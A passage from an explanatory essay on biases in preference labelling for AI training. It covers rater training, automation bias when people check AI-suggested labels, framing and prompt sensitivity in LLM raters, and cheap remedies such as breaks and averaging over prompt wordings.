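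In one exception, training people to add up points made their answers fit the partial return model much better, but the rewards learned from those answers were worse than those learned from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from such labels. An algorithm may therefore fail to learn what raters want even when their answers fit the model it uses.

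It is harder to tell whether training raters improves the measurement or steers the raters when there is no known score to check their labels against. Suppose a developer trains raters to judge essays by the strength of their arguments, and they stop preferring the funnier essay. They may have learned to separate strength of argument from humour, or they may just be applying the developer's taste. To find out, the developer could let trained and untrained raters choose essays to read in their own time. If the trained raters' labels predicted their own later choices better than the untrained raters' labels predicted theirs, training would have improved the measurement. If the trained raters' labels only agreed more with the developer's rule, training would have steered them.

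Changing the question is easier to defend if the developer reports the answers as answers to that question. A label for "better immediate outcomes" accurately records immediate outcomes, but not overall preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting labels for both partial return and regret. Partial return can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret can show that buying the ticket was a mistake. Collecting both might help with the risky financial advice that usually turns out well, because a rater could like the result and still mark the decision down. These experiments did not test that use, and in most chatbot comparisons, where each answer counts as a single step, the partial-return and regret models make the same prediction.

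### Checking suggested labels

Developers can save time by having an AI system suggest labels for people to check, but raters then see an answer before forming their own. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to such suggestions. They paid 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures from ten tables in company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had in fact prepared the suggestions by hand, so they knew which were wrong.

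Beck and colleagues randomly varied three features of the task. Some people had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the people could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. They then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

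People who had to supply a correction rejected fewer suggestions than those who only had to reject them. They missed more errors but also changed fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group. The difference in accuracy disappeared after adjusting for other factors, but the difference in rejections remained.

Overall accuracy can rise while one kind of error becomes more common. Suppose annotators review 1,000 AI suggestions, 900 of which are right, and having to supply a correction makes them 5 percentage points less likely to reject any suggestion. They will make 45 fewer needless changes and miss 5 more errors, so accuracy rises by 4 points. But needless changes by different people are probably scattered, while missed errors follow any pattern in the AI's mistakes. A model trained on these labels could learn that pattern.

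Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggested labels and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a label doesn't create more work for the person who rejects it. This is sensible, but they didn't test it, and it means paying two groups.

Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a meaningful effect. How often people caught a mistake depended much more on its type. They caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the labelling rules, so paying people to try harder won't help much if they don't know those rules.

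About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those less favourable to AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. A developer might conclude that sceptics make better checkers, but more than half of the suggestions in this test were wrong, which favours anyone inclined to reject them. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly changes 25% of correct labels, while an enthusiast catches 60% and changes 20%:

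| Share of wrong suggestions | Sceptic's accuracy | Enthusiast's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 7, as in the experiment | 72% | 69% |
| 1 in 20 | 75% | 79% |

With a good AI system, then, the enthusiast could be more accurate overall, even though the sceptic would catch more of the system's errors. A mixture of both is probably safer than only one kind, especially as AI developers may lean towards trusting the suggestions. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much error the suggestions caused.

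### Do AI raters avoid the problem?

A developer could also let AI do all the labelling. An AI rater doesn't get hungry or tired, which removes one source of projection bias. But it learned from human text and may have copied people's errors. It may also respond to details of a prompt that people would ignore.

In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) took 1,000 clearly positive or negative sentences from Amazon reviews and had GPT-4 add a clause with the opposite feeling to each, such as a complaint about the price after praise for a product. Five people and eleven models then judged whether each new sentence was positive or negative overall.

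All the models' judgments correlated with people's. The correlation was 0.52 for GPT-3.5, 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5-mini, though most models from other companies were closer to people. Both people and models changed their judgment more readily when a positive clause followed a negative sentence than the other way round.

This similarity isn't good evidence of a shared bias, because the added clause gives new information. Someone who reads that a good product is overpriced should think a little less of it. In a more relevant test, Lior and colleagues changed the style of the added clause but kept its facts, and models gave the same label in just over 70% of cases. Some of the labels that changed only moved to "neutral", but many still depended on wording that shouldn't have mattered.

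Malberg and colleagues ran a broader test, although their 20 models date from 2024. The average score for framing was 0.41 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. To test for the illusion of control, they told each model that an organisation had hired it to supervise an activity that usually succeeds 50% of the time, then asked it to estimate its own chance of success. Most versions of the prompt added one of Langer's four features, such as competition or freedom of choice. Any answer above 50% counted as an illusion of control. GPT-4o scored 0.15, which is the score their usual formula would give a model that always answered about 59%.

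A modest score is reassuring, but the test can't separate an illusion of control from ordinary optimism. An estimate above the average could even be reasonable if the prompt says that the model knows the activity very well.

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) uses a task with a clearer right answer. The task shows the model a possible cause and an outcome over many trials. The outcome is equally likely with or without the cause, so anyone who says the cause works is wrong. But the task measures false beliefs about causes in general, not about one's own influence.

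Tests in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) make it less likely that models simply copy human framing effects. Like people, the seven models tested let an irrelevant number influence their estimates. But their average framing score was −0.336, meaning that gain and loss wordings shifted their answers in the opposite direction from people's. The tests used only five items per bias, so the exact size of the effect may not apply to other questions.

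*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a model called Jev. In an edited version of a framing problem, Jev chose the certain option all 1,000 times, so a developer who recorded only its choices would have found no framing effect. But describing the outcomes as losses lowered the probability Jev gave to the risky option by an average of 10.7 percentage points, whereas this wording usually makes people more willing to take risks. The drop was 14.2 points when the certain option came first and 7.1 when it came second.

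If a model has copied a bias from people, the bias should go in the same direction as theirs, appear in unfamiliar scenarios and persist when irrelevant details change, such as the order of answers. If its size or direction changes with those details, the model is probably just sensitive to prompts. Jev's results look more like prompt sensitivity, while the influence of irrelevant numbers looks more like a copied bias.

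Better preference labels alone may not remove a copied bias from an AI rater, because the bias may come from pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on different sets of instructions. Models fine-tuned on the same set should have similar biases if the instructions are the source, whereas a bias from pretraining should persist when the instructions change. In these models, the biases come mainly from pretraining, though fine-tuning modifies them.

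Prompt sensitivity can be reduced more practically, by averaging labels over many prompts. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) finds that equivalent prompts can produce different labels, particularly on tasks that call for interpretation, and recommends testing a set of prompts as one would calibrate a measuring instrument. If a developer uses a single prompt, a quirk of its wording can affect every label in the dataset, but AI labels are cheap enough to collect with many prompts. If equivalent wordings typically shift the share of positive labels by 6 percentage points in random directions, averaging over ten wordings reduces the typical error to about 2 points, though it does not reduce a bias that appears under all ten.

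*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that AI raters' answers depended on the order of two options and on whether questions were asked together or separately. It recommends randomising the order, which is much the same advice as for people. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that showing an AI judge earlier scores compromises its independence, much as suggested labels can influence a person.

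People can check a sample of the AI's labels to estimate their error. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) describes a method that does this with 95% confidence after people have reviewed 6–16% of the labels. But if the reviewers answer the same slanted question as the AI, the wording may bias both in the same way, so the sample should include more than one wording.

AI raters also aren't a dependable way to test remedies meant for people. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), GPT-4.1 reproduced human biases best, while the newer GPT-5 models did poorly. A remedy that works on AI raters may therefore be correcting errors that human raters don't make.

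### Remedies for false control and mistaken forecasts

None of these experiments tested a remedy for the illusion of control or projection bias on real labelling work. The obvious remedy for overestimated control is to measure the outcome instead of asking people about it, as METR did by logging developers' times. Telling raters about a machine's limits can change their labels, but the developer has to know those limits. Warnings may not be enough, since people who had passed a quiz about a supposedly harmful AI system still expected to work faster with it.

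Practice with clear feedback might work better. In an exercise like the task with the useless cause, a developer could show raters 20 prompts that someone had reworded and 20 that the chatbot had answered again without any rewording, with 12 improved answers in each group. Raters who thought that rewording had helped would see that it made no difference. The developer could then test whether these raters scored more accurately how well a model follows instructions.

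The most direct remedy for projection bias is to ask people when they are in the state that matters. If a chatbot is for people in a hurry, hurried users should compare its answers. They then don't have to predict what they would prefer in a different state, but finding such people at the right moment is slow, and it is impossible if the relevant state is months away. Hindsight feedback helps only if the person experiences the later state or can imagine it well. Bonuses for accuracy look unpromising, because the tired people who guessed how much work fresh people would do made large errors despite being offered them.

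Breaks are cheaper and easy to test. In the test suggested earlier, raters compare answers for an imagined user after five or twenty dull items. The developer would only need to add a third group that rests for ten minutes after the twenty. If the tired group's labels differed from the fresh group's but the rested group's matched them, a break would be enough. If all three groups gave the same labels, tiredness wouldn't be affecting that task, and the developer could spend the money on a second wording.
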